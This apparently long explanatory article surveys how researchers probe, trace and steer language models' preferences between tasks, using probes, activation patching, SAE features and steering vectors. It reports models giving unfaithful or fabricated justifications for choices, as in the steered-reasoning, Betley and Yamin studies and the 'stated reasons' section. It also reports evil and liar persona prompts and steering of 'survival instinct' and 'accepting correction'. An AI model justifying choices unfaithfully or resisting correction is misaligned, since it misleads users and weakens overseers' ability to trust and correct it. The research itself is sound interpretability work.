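Gilg and colleagues then tried to reverse a preference that training had made strong. They took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request on the same topic. They followed every request with a prewritten reply that complied, and measured the probe's score at the end of that reply. When Gemma had its assistant persona, the harmful conversations scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. When the researchers added a prompt casting the model as Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting, the harmful conversations scored 1.15 higher.

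The text encoder's probe started from a similar gap of −3.23. The evil prompt shrank this gap by about two-thirds, to −1.01, moving it in the same direction as Gemma's but not reversing it. A prompt for a different persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has an inner life, reduced Gemma's gap without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the flip.

Other versions of the test gave mixed results.

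| What the probe compared | Effect of persona prompts on Gemma-3-27B | Effect of persona prompts on Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless tasks, read after the request | Evil prompt shrinks the gap | Evil prompt shrinks the gap |
| Harmful and harmless tasks, read after the reply | Evil prompt reverses the gap | Evil prompt shrinks the gap |
| True and false statements | Lying prompts reverse the gap | Effects are smaller |
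| Left-wing and right-wing statements, read after the reply | Gap is large for a Democrat and near zero for a Republican | Partisan prompts reverse the gap |

The evil persona reversed the scores for harmful tasks in only one of four cases. When the researchers read the activations after the request, the encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks more clearly than the preference vector did. Without a persona prompt, the two did about equally well on truth and politics. An instruction to lie even reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements.

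An encoder's scores can reverse even though it has no task preferences, so a reversal alone doesn't show that a probe is tracking the model's valuation. The evidence from the evil persona depends on Gemma's scores after the reply, where the encoder's scores didn't show the same change. The cheese prompts and the biographies are stronger evidence because they worked on both models, although an encoder that processes the whole prompt might also track some of those edits.

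### Truth and goodness on one axis

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false everyday claims that both models could reliably judge. The average scores of the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, it would correctly sort a random pair of one true and one false claim about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

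One explanation is that the assistant prefers stating truths to stating falsehoods, so the probe is still measuring a preference. Another is that the direction encodes something broader, such as approval or agreement, of which favouring a task is one instance. When the prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference fell from 1.9 to −1.84. Both explanations predict this, since a liar would prefer to say false things and might also endorse them.

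Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give evidence for the broader reading in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model answered by choosing a letter or by giving a rating from 0 to 9. They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the directions, or components, along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26% of the variation, and an activation's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdict. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

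To test whether the axis affects judgments, Lu and colleagues added it to the model's activations at layer 28. The model's ratings of the value statements shifted as expected, and so did its judgments of whether news headlines were positive or negative, a task they had not used to find the axis. The headline task used the letters M and N where the value task had used A and B, so the shift wasn't simply a bias towards one letter. Adding the axis also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no reliable effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

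The researchers then derived two more axes, one from judgments of whether words were positive or negative, and one from facts about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b". Positions along the original axis correlated with positions along these two at 0.96 and 0.995, respectively. The researchers named the original axis the Valence-Assent Axis because it appeared to encode both what the model treats as good (valence) and what it treats as true (assent).

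The steering results are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the second correlation. True and false statements form two groups, and positions along any two directions that separate the groups widely will be closely correlated, even if the directions differ. The axis also seems to reflect the model's own judgment more than the facts, since in smaller models it matched the models' answers better than the correct answers.

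Lu and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering questions about alphabetical order and general knowledge, while they steered it along the axis towards the wrong answer. The model often produced a logically consistent argument that contained a false claim. For example, it justified placing "ice" before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". In other cases it used evidence selectively. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

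In essays on disputed topics, the model also argued for whichever side the edit favoured. With the edit at full strength, a language model acting as judge still rated the reasoning as sound in 67% of essays when the edit pushed towards opposition and 37% when it pushed towards support. Lu and colleagues tested eight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All were more likely to give coherent but false arguments under stronger steering, and larger models were no less affected.

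If task preferences work the same way, a model that has come to favour debugging will give sensible reasons for it whatever caused the change, so those reasons will be poor evidence of the cause. It is unclear whether the two studies found the same direction, because they used different models and different prompts. Lu and colleagues took activations after asking for a verdict, while Gilg and colleagues took them from a task with no question attached.

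### More than one direction

A successful probe might suggest that the model stores its preferences along a single direction. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Removing a direction w means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

For the earlier toy activation x = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the probe's reading is 3.6 and the length of w is 1. Subtracting 3.6w from x gives x′ = (−0.16, −1, 0.12), for which the reading is zero.

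Each new probe predicted utilities almost as well as the first on tasks similar to those in training, but accuracy on unseen topics fell sharply after the first removal. The later probes had apparently learned facts about particular topics, so a high correlation on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a probe has found a general preference.

Persona prompts complicate the result. Across about 20 of them, the second direction predicted the persona's utilities almost as well as the first (median correlation 0.55 versus 0.58). The third direction's correlation averaged about 0.50 for personas with positive interests but only 0.16 for those whose prompts reversed the usual preferences. At least two directions therefore carry information about how preferences shift with context.

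Removing the preference vector barely changes Gemma's choices. When the researchers removed it from every token's activation, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering with the vector worked best. When they removed a random direction instead, 75% to 96% stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues think many other directions contribute to the choice, so the model can do without this one, while removing a random direction may damage some that it needs. They also acknowledge that removing one direction from a 5,376-dimensional space may be too small a change to affect the choices.

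### Separate scores or a comparison

A utility score gives each option its own number, but a model might represent only which of two options it prefers. Kirin argued for the second possibility in the first version of a study of Ouro. A probe trained on the difference between two replies reached 84.5% accuracy, while a probe that labelled each reply separately as preferred or rejected was right only 21.75% of the time.

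A score so far below the 50% expected from guessing is a warning sign. In most cases, one reply from a pair was in the training set and the other was in the test set. The probe had learned to recognise the conversation the two replies shared, so it gave the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. When both replies in a pair were kept in the same set, the two kinds of probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% and 60.8% of pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

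Kirin has since withdrawn the claim and points out that linear probes could never have settled the question. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two replies, then

w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂

A linear probe gives the same result whether it scores the difference between two replies' activations or scores each reply and subtracts. This need not hold for a nonlinear network, so Kirin trained one that processed both replies together and another that scored them separately. The first was right in 65.6% of pairs and the second in 64.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the advantage is real or negligible.

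Two other errors in the study are easy to repeat. A more elaborate network reached 95% accuracy in tests that always listed the preferred reply first. When Kirin listed it second, accuracy fell to 19%, because the network had mostly learned to favour the first reply. In a later version, a length limit cut off the ends of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differed, so 8% of the test pairs had identical inputs and counted as errors.

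Kirin's probes predict people's preferences, which may be harder to read from a model than its own choices. Gilg and colleagues show that some information about a task's value is present before the model has another task to compare it with. They don't show that the model uses this information when it chooses between two tasks, and it could still compute a comparison at that point.

### What follows for welfare

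Philosophers have proposed two main ways an AI system could come to matter morally, and *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* relates the probes to both. In the first, a system matters if it pursues goals through the right kind of mental states, and desires are the most likely candidate. According to Butlin, many philosophical accounts treat desires as evaluative representations that drive behaviour, perhaps with some further features. A representation that tracks what a model favours and influences its choices would partly fit that description. If a thorough search found no such representation, that would be evidence against the model having desires.

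On the second route, a system matters if it is sentient. The probes provide much less evidence here, because the experiments define value by what the model chooses, not by what it might feel. It is also unclear whether consciousness and evaluative representations are together enough to produce experiences that feel good or bad.

A probe on the activations of the base version of Gemma predicted the assistant's utilities on unseen topics with a correlation of 0.63, which calls for caution on both routes. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, and it is not a plausible candidate for an agent with goals. One possible explanation is that a base model learns to represent what any character in a text would value, and that the assistant later uses the same mechanism. That would be another reason to look for desires in the character rather than in the model.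 The other possible explanation is that the base model has only learned complicated descriptive features that happen to correlate with value, much as an animal might register that an action leads to food without representing the food as good.

If the second explanation is right, some of the accuracy of probes on chat models may come from the same descriptive features. The correlation on new tasks is then weak evidence that the probes detect desire. The tests that changed the model's preferences while keeping the task the same are better evidence, and they suggest that the probes track how the model evaluates the task. But a direction that also separates true statements from false ones may encode something closer to agreement than to wanting.

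## Tracing why the model chose one option over the other

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a valuation of debugging, but not that this valuation caused the reply "A". To find the cause, researchers split the reply into contributions from parts of the network, swap activations between runs, or follow individual features through the layers. Each method can give misleading results, so a convincing explanation usually needs more than one.

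### Splitting the gap between "A" and "B"

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can write the logit gap z(A) − z(B), which equals the log-odds of replying "A", as a sum of contributions from feed-forward layers and attention heads. A layer's attention consists of many heads, each of which moves information between tokens separately. If part c of the network adds the vector f at the last token, its direct contribution to the gap is

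contribution of c = (w_A − w_B) · f / RMS

Here w_A and w_B are the vectors that turn the final activation into the logits for A and B. RMS is the root mean square of that activation's entries, which many models use to rescale it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied a four-letter version of this method, called logit attribution, to DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

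Suppose that w_A − w_B is (1, −2, 2), a head adds (0.6, −0.3, 0.5), and the RMS is 2. The head then contributes (0.6 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.1 to the gap.

In the running example, the log-odds of choosing debugging were 2.2 when it came first and 0.2 when it came second. Debugging is option B when it comes second, so z(A) − z(B) is −0.2 in that case. The gap might break down as follows, with invented numbers.

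| Part of the model | Debugging is A | Debugging is B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Head 2 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| One feed-forward layer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gap, z(A) − z(B) | +2.2 | −0.2 |

Head 1's contribution changes sign when the tasks are swapped, so it depends on the position of debugging. Head 2 and the feed-forward layer favour A whichever task is there. The parts that follow the task contribute 1.2, which matches the earlier estimate of the preference, and the parts that favour A contribute 1.0, which matches the earlier estimate of the order effect.

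Real models are also biased towards particular letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a small Qwen model favoured A at layer 20, whichever letter it went on to choose, and that this bias had mostly disappeared by layer 22.

Logit attribution measures only direct contributions. One head in Chinchilla's layer 24 affected the answer far more than its direct contribution suggested, because it supplied information to heads in later layers.

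### Letter bias and position bias

The 1.0 that favours A could be a bias towards the letter A or towards whichever option comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving an answer from slot to slot can't separate the two, because its letter changes along with its position. Reversing the labels separates them by keeping the position fixed while the letter changes. If debugging comes first but is labelled B, a position bias would leave its log-odds at 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, while a letter bias would lower them to 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2.

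Both kinds of bias seem to occur. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* found that some models avoided option D, which could reflect a bias against either the label or the position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models picked earlier options more often as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The drift persisted with the options numbered in reverse, which points to a position bias.

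These biases can be large. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model's score fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from (A) to (B). Larger models were less biased, and prompting models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all of them.

A bias of this kind is easy to notice in an exam because the model gets questions wrong, but a choice between two tasks has no correct answer to check against. If the gap were +2.2 in both orders, the model would choose debugging 90% of the time when it came first and 10% when it came second. A researcher who tested only one order would mistake this bias for a strong preference between the tasks.

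### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching captures indirect effects as well as direct ones. Researchers call the run that supplies the activation "clean" and the run that receives it "corrupted". The recovered fraction measures how far the patch restores the clean result:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All three terms can be logit gaps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the same ratio with the logit of the clean answer instead.

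Take the prompt with debugging in slot A as clean, with a gap of 2.2, and the swapped prompt as corrupted, with a gap of −0.2. Suppose that patching Head 1's output raises the gap to 1.6. The recovered fraction is

(1.6 − (−0.2)) / (2.2 − (−0.2)) = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75

Logit attribution would have predicted a gap of 2.0, because the patch changes Head 1's contribution from −1.1 to +1.1. Later parts of the model must have offset the other 0.4. In Chinchilla, too, the two parts with the largest direct contributions had clearly smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but didn't test this.

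A recovered fraction above 1 means the patch overshot, and a negative fraction means it moved the answer the wrong way. Fractions for different parts don't have to add up to 1, since two parts on the same path may each recover most of the gap.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can find. Swapping the tasks changes which slot debugging is in but not how much the model favours it, so the patch above locates the activations that carry the slot. To locate the valuation, the researcher can leave the tasks in place and add a sentence saying that the model hates programming. Suppose this lowers the gap from 2.2 to −1.0. Restoring the clean activations on the words of the debugging task, at one middle layer, then raises it to 0.6. The recovered fraction is 1.6 / 3.2, or 0.5, so those activations can account for about half of the change.

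Neither experiment would detect head 2. Its output is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching it changes nothing, even though it adds 0.7 to the gap every time. Patching explains only the differences between two runs, so finding a constant bias requires another method.

### How a favoured option becomes a letter

Lieberum and colleagues traced how Chinchilla answers four-option exam questions. They found that 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. Patching all 45 components together restored most of the model's accuracy. In the circuit they propose, some heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit.

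A smaller Chinchilla model, with 7 billion parameters, got 26% of questions right when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead. So a small model that seems to have no preferences may have preferences that it can't express as letters.

Wiegreffe and colleagues later found the same split between attention heads and feed-forward layers in smaller open models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a single attention head produced the decisive effect at layer 24. The feed-forward layers mostly raised the scores of all four answer letters together, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

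Both studies concentrated on the last token. Wong and colleagues looked earlier in the prompt, in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winner's position but no longer its letter. Close to the answer, they could identify its letter but not its position. The models apparently choose an option first and find its letter afterwards.

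When Wong and colleagues used patching to replace the part of the activation that the probes read just after the last option, the answer hardly changed. The same edit had a strong effect when made at the last token before the answer. So the probes can identify the winner early on, but the answer hardly depends on the information they read there. The model may rely on information stored at other tokens, or in a form that the probes miss.

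In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model switch options by taking factual questions that Llama-3 answered correctly and adding passages that argued for a wrong answer. A few attention heads in the middle layers, which they call decision heads, accounted for most of the switches. These heads copy whichever option they attend to. Most of the main head's effect came from where it attended. Restoring its whole output raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points on average, and restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42.1.

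Earlier heads write something like a score onto the tokens of each option, and the option with the highest score receives the most attention. When Sun and colleagues raised the score of an option they selected, models from four families picked it more often.

A preference could work in the same way. The model's valuation of debugging would raise the score on the debugging tokens, and a decision head would attend to them and copy their slot to the last token. This is still a hypothesis, because these studies used questions with correct answers.

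Gilg and colleagues tested the later part of this route on real choices between tasks. They ran Gemma-3-27B on 4,950 pairs of tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn from one order into the other. Copying it at every layer reversed 56.9% of the choices. Copying it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35. The model has apparently already used the information by layer 35, although a probe can still read the preference there.

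To find out what the activation carries, the researchers changed the prompt that received it.

| Prompt receiving the activation | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Same tasks and labels | about 84% |
| Same tasks, with labels 1 and 2 in place of A and B | about 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | about 31% |

The letters evidently matter little, and some of the signal means "choose this slot" regardless of what the slot contains. Gilg and colleagues attribute the remaining 53 points to a signal about the preferred task, but call their evidence tentative.

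That interpretation has a problem. If the model prefers debugging in both orders, the copied activation comes from a run in which debugging was in the other slot. When the copied activation reverses the choice, the model picks that slot even though it now contains the task it prefers less. The lower rate with unrelated tasks might instead mean that a stored slot has less influence when the model strongly prefers one of the new tasks.

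### Following features through the layers

Heads and layers are large units, and knowing that Head 1 mattered doesn't reveal what about debugging mattered. SAE features can give a more specific answer. A feature's contribution to the gap is approximately

contribution of feature i = aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which gives the change in the gap for a small change in each entry of the activation. Suppose a feature for program code has an activity of 5 and dᵢ · g is 0.02, while a feature for error messages has an activity of 3 and dᵢ · g is 0.2. The code feature contributes 0.1 and the error-message feature contributes 0.6. The most active feature isn't necessarily the one that matters for the choice.

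An attribution graph extends this calculation to chains of features. Each node is a feature, and each link shows how much of a later feature's activity comes from an earlier one. Suppose a later feature, active when the model favours the first option, has an activity of 2.0. The error-message feature supplies 1.2 of this, the code feature 0.2, and sources the SAE doesn't capture 0.6. If the later feature adds 1.0 to the gap, 60% of that, or 0.6, traces back to the error-message feature.

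The uncaptured 0.6 of activity is one limit of the method. Another is that these graphs usually treat attention patterns as fixed. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the answer switched mainly because attention changed. A graph might therefore show information flowing from option A to the reply without explaining why the model attended to option A. Researchers have to check the links by changing a feature and seeing whether later features and the answer change.

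### Generous and selfish choices

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used SAE features to trace a choice about money. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives a sum such as $100 and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. They took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and calculated their probability-weighted average.

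Two prompts differed only in whether they described the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With no such description it gave away 46.4%, so the word "selfish" accounts for most of the difference.

To find features related to this contrast, the researchers subtracted the selfish activation at the last token from the generous one, layer by layer. Each feature's score was the dot product of this difference, δ, with the feature's direction:

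Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ

The score measures how far apart the two prompts are along the feature's direction. It doesn't measure how the feature affects the amount given, so at this stage the features are only candidates.

The researchers repeated the calculation with eight more pairs of prompts, which varied the sum of money, the wording and the adjectives. For each pair, they listed the active features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, up to 1,000 per layer. They kept the features that were on all nine lists and whose scores always had the same sign. From these, they chose the 2,048 with the largest average scores as candidates. The model has more than eight million features across its 32 layers, and the candidates were most common around layer 20.

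Zhang and colleagues then recorded which candidate features were active on 90 questions that call for quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and on 90 that call for multi-step reasoning, such as school mathematics. They labelled 327 features "System 1" and 328 "System 2", after the psychological distinction between intuitive and deliberate thinking. They also labelled features by the words each one made more probable. Among features related to strategy, 67.4% promoted self-interested words, such as "zero", and 32.6% promoted words about fairness, such as "equal". Among features related to sentiment, 89.9% promoted negative words, such as "hate".

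Patching showed which candidates affected the amount. The researchers ran the model on the generous prompt and replaced the activity of selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. The recovered fraction, in the last column below, is each drop divided by 27.0, the difference in points between the two prompts.

| Features replaced | Drop in share given | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
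| System 2 | 10.3 points | 0.38 |
| System 1 | 1.0 point | 0.04 |
| Random unlabelled candidates, same number | 0.6 points | 0.02 |

Patching in the opposite direction, from generous to selfish, raised giving in a similar pattern. The 655 labelled features together had almost the same effect as all 2,048 candidates, and the other 1,393 had little effect. Strategy features changed the amount given substantially, but sentiment features hardly changed it.

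These results are good evidence that much of the effect of the word "selfish" on the model's answer passes through a small set of features. They are weaker evidence about why the model gives 46.4% when nobody tells it how to behave. However, a vector built from the labelled features also changed how much the model gave under the neutral prompt and in other games.

### What the feature labels establish

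The patching results don't necessarily mean that the model reasons its way to generosity, because the feature labels are relative. Zhang and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on reasoning questions than on quick-judgment questions, then labelled the top and bottom thirds. A feature active on 50 reasoning questions and 40 quick-judgment questions could still be labelled "System 1" if enough other features leaned further towards reasoning to put it in the bottom third.

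The two groups also differ in location, with System 1 features more common in layers 13 to 20 and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26. System 2 features may have a larger effect because they are closer to the output, by which point the amount is largely determined. Comparing features from the same layers would test this.

Another possibility is that System 2 features concern quantities, since some of the reasoning questions are mathematics problems and the Dictator Game asks for a number. Adding the vector barely changed the model's answers to three puzzles that also ask for a number. This suggests that the vector doesn't disturb numerical answers in general, but three puzzles with fixed solutions are a narrow test.

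Zhang and colleagues say that their labels are only descriptive and don't establish human-like thinking. They also suggest that the many negative-sentiment features may relate to avoiding feelings such as guilt. Their experiments give this little support, because patching the sentiment features had almost no effect on giving.

A feature's label is more credible when it correctly predicts something new. In the ordinary game, the model starts by giving away less than 50% of the money, so strengthening a feature for equal splits or a feature for generosity should increase the gift. If a prompt leads the model to give away 80%, strengthening the equal-split feature should reduce the gift towards 50%, while strengthening the generosity feature should increase it.

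### Attention heads behind stereotyped rankings

*SCoUT*, by Wu, Li and Xue, used probes to search for relevant heads. It asked models which of two social groups was warmer or more competent, and fitted Thurstone scores for 98 groups to the answers. The scores reflect judgments about groups rather than preferences for them, but they also come from forced choices. *SCoUT* then trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the scores. The best heads reached rank correlations of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. Luck probably inflated these correlations somewhat, because they are the highest among thousands of heads and there were only 98 groups.

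Wu and colleagues then pushed the most predictive heads along their probes' directions while the model wrote reviews of professors. A separate classifier rated how warm and communal the language was. The average rating was 57.5 without a push, 86.7 with a positive push and 40.4 with a negative one. However, the negative push raised the rating for Hispanic men by 7.7 points.

The heads can influence how the model writes about people, but the experiment doesn't show whether they produced the original rankings, because the researchers edited the heads during a different task. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so equally strong edits to other heads might have worked just as well. Patching the heads while the model compares two groups would address the first problem.

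### Changing one detail of the prompt

Researchers can also look for the cause of a choice in the prompt. In a method sometimes called model forensics, they start with a surprising choice, list possible reasons for it, and, for each one, make the smallest edit to the prompt that removes it. Replacing "generous" with "selfish" in the Dictator Game is one such edit. Sun and colleagues replaced the key names in their persuasive passages with anonymous ones and found which layers responded to those names.

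Suppose an investigator wants to know why the model prefers to "debug a short program". The log-odds of that choice are 1.2, accounting for both orders of the options. Changing "short" to "brief" gives 1.1, so a change in wording that keeps the meaning shifts the log-odds by 0.1. Changing "program" to "spreadsheet" gives 1.0, and changing "short" to "long" gives 0.1. The preference seems to depend much more on the length of the job than on programming.

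This method requires no access to activations, so it works on models that outsiders can only query. But even a one-word edit can change several things. For example, a long program is also harder to debug, so the model may be avoiding difficulty instead of length. To separate the two, the investigator could compare a long, easy program with a short, difficult one. Minimal edits also produce good prompt pairs for patching, because few activations differ between the prompts for irrelevant reasons.

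### When a trace is wrong

Patching along a single direction can create an effect that doesn't occur in normal operation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records whether the model favours debugging, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second entry, but it is always 0. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). A researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two entries:

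patched = (−1, 0) + [v · ((1, 0) − (−1, 0))] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the answer changes. No ordinary prompt affects the answer this way, but the researcher might mistakenly conclude that v carries the preference. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, which reveals the mistake.

However, a mismatch between the two kinds of patch doesn't prove an illusion. In one of Wong and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, patching along a probe's direction recovered 0.75 of the effect, while patching the whole activation recovered only 0.18. They think patching the whole activation also brought in text that didn't match the rest of the prompt. But an illusion could produce the same pattern, so a case like this needs further tests.

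Backup components cause the opposite error by making an important part look unimportant. Suppose Head 1 normally contributes 1.1 to the gap, and another head contributes 0.9 only when Head 1 is missing. Removing Head 1 then lowers the gap by only 0.2. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour explained some of their confusing patching results. Similar redundancy may explain why removing the preference vector from Gemma hardly affects its choices. Researchers can look for backups by removing several parts together, or by removing one part while holding later parts at their original values.

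Several explanations can also fit the same data. On ordinary exam questions, Chinchilla's correct letter heads might select "the second item" or "the letter B", and both explanations predict the same answers. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels with random capital letters. Their simplified version of the heads, built from questions labelled A to D, recovered only a third to half of the effect on the model's prediction error on these relabelled questions. The heads apparently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to its letter.

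Sometimes two groups of attention heads can each produce the same choice, so patching either group will restore the answer. This matters more to someone who wants to guarantee that the model can't make that choice again than to someone who only wants to change it, because blocking one group may leave the other intact.

### The model's stated reasons

Asking the model why it chose debugging would be simpler, but its answer may not be faithful. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it matches what produced the choice. An unfaithful reason may omit a cause or name something that had no effect. In the invented breakdown, 1.0 of the gap of 2.2 came from parts that favour the letter A, so if the model replied only that fixing errors is useful, it would omit a cause.

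Models can give unfaithful accounts of their choices. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward certain verdicts, the models argued for those verdicts. In a study by Betley and colleagues, models insisted that biased estimates were accurate. In another by Yamin and colleagues, the costs that models stated often didn't fit their medical decisions.

Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to choose the final letter. Thinking step by step reduces position bias, which suggests that this text changes how models choose. A trace of an immediate reply may therefore not explain a reply that follows several paragraphs of reasoning.

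An investigator can edit the model's reasoning to test whether it influences the answer. Suppose the model writes that debugging is more useful and then answers "A" with a gap of 2.2. If changing that sentence to favour the product description lowers the gap to −1.5, the sentence influenced the answer. The sentence may still not be the original cause, because a bias towards the first option could have led the model to write it. Asking for the reasoning again with the tasks in reverse order would help to check for this bias. If the model now argues that the product description is more useful, its reasons depend on the order of the options, even though it never mentions the order.

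## Steering the choice by editing activations

If a model's choice depends on an internal valuation, changing that valuation should change the choice. Researchers test this by adding a vector to the model's activations as it processes the options. If the edit works, it also gives developers a way to adjust a preference without retraining the model.

### The formula and its four decisions

At a chosen layer and token, steering replaces the activation h with

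h′ = h + c × N × v

Here v is a vector of length 1, N is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c is the steering coefficient.

Even a small coefficient can be a larger push than its value suggests. Gemma-3-27B's activations have 5,376 entries. If an activation were spread evenly over that many perpendicular directions, its component along each would be 1/√5376, or about 1.4%, of its length. A coefficient of 0.06 would be more than four times that. Real activations are much less even, so this is only a rough guide.

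Researchers have to decide where v comes from, which layer and tokens to add it to, and how large to make c. They also express strength in different ways. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) multiply a vector of length 1 by up to 900. Comparing that with a coefficient of 0.06 requires knowing N.

### Where the vector comes from

Steering vectors are often computed from pairs of contrasting answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. Each question appears in two prompts, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one at that letter, and averaging the differences over 250 questions, gives a vector for impatience.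 The impatient answer has to be A in some questions and B in others, or the vector will also steer the model towards one letter.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared averaging with two other ways to turn such pairs into a vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and the other method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Im and Li steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 on two-option questions about seven behaviours. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, first with the vector pushing against the behaviour and then with the vector pushing towards it.

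| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of the differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 24% to 86% | 51% to 64% | 37% to 79% |
| Survival instinct | 22% to 62% | 34% to 55% | 34% to 43% |
| Seeking wealth | 28% to 64% | 44% to 54% | 36% to 56% |

PCA can miss the useful direction. Suppose that three pairs of activations differ by (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The mean difference is (2, 0), which is what the pairs have in common. The differences vary only in their second entry, so PCA returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the useful direction. Lu and colleagues got a working axis from PCA because the activations they used happened to vary mainly with the model's verdict.

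Im and Li also prove that, of all single vectors, adding the mean difference to the activations of the unwanted answers brings them closest to those of the wanted ones, measured by average squared distance. The proof concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee the largest effect on the model's answers. The classifier's vector may have done worse partly because it changed the activations less, since it was much shorter than the mean difference and Im and Li multiplied both by at most 3. When the model answered in its own words, the classifier's vector had the larger effect on all three behaviours in the table.

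Researchers can also train the vector directly on the outputs they want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes vectors trained so that adding them makes a model more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting them makes it less likely. This method suits researchers who only want control, but it gives weaker support for an explanation because the trained vector may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

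The preference vector is derived from the model's own choices, so researchers don't have to guess which words or answers express the preference. If editing activations along this vector also changes the choices, that is evidence of an evaluative representation beyond what predicting the choices can provide.

### Steering attitudes to risk

Zhu and colleagues built a vector for risk in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a smaller Google model, using the model's choices between pairs of gambles. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. After each choice, the researchers paired the gamble the model chose with a new one drawn at random. They repeated this for 3,000 choices, shuffling the order within each pair and giving the model no record of earlier rounds.

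The sequence of winners is a Markov chain: each step depends only on the current gamble. Attractive gambles keep winning for longer, so the chain spends more time on them. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the chain's long-run visits to each gamble are proportional to e^u, where u is the gamble's utility score. A gamble that beats another 73% of the time therefore gets 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, times as many visits. The chain maps preferences over every possible mix of probabilities, whereas fitted scores cover only a fixed pool of options. But the map will be wrong too if one utility per gamble can't explain the choices.

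The researchers then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and saved the activations. They used lasso regression to predict the map from these activations. Like the ridge regression used for the preference vector, lasso penalises large weights, but it penalises their absolute size and so sets many to exactly zero. The researchers rescaled the resulting weights to length 1 and used them as the steering vector.

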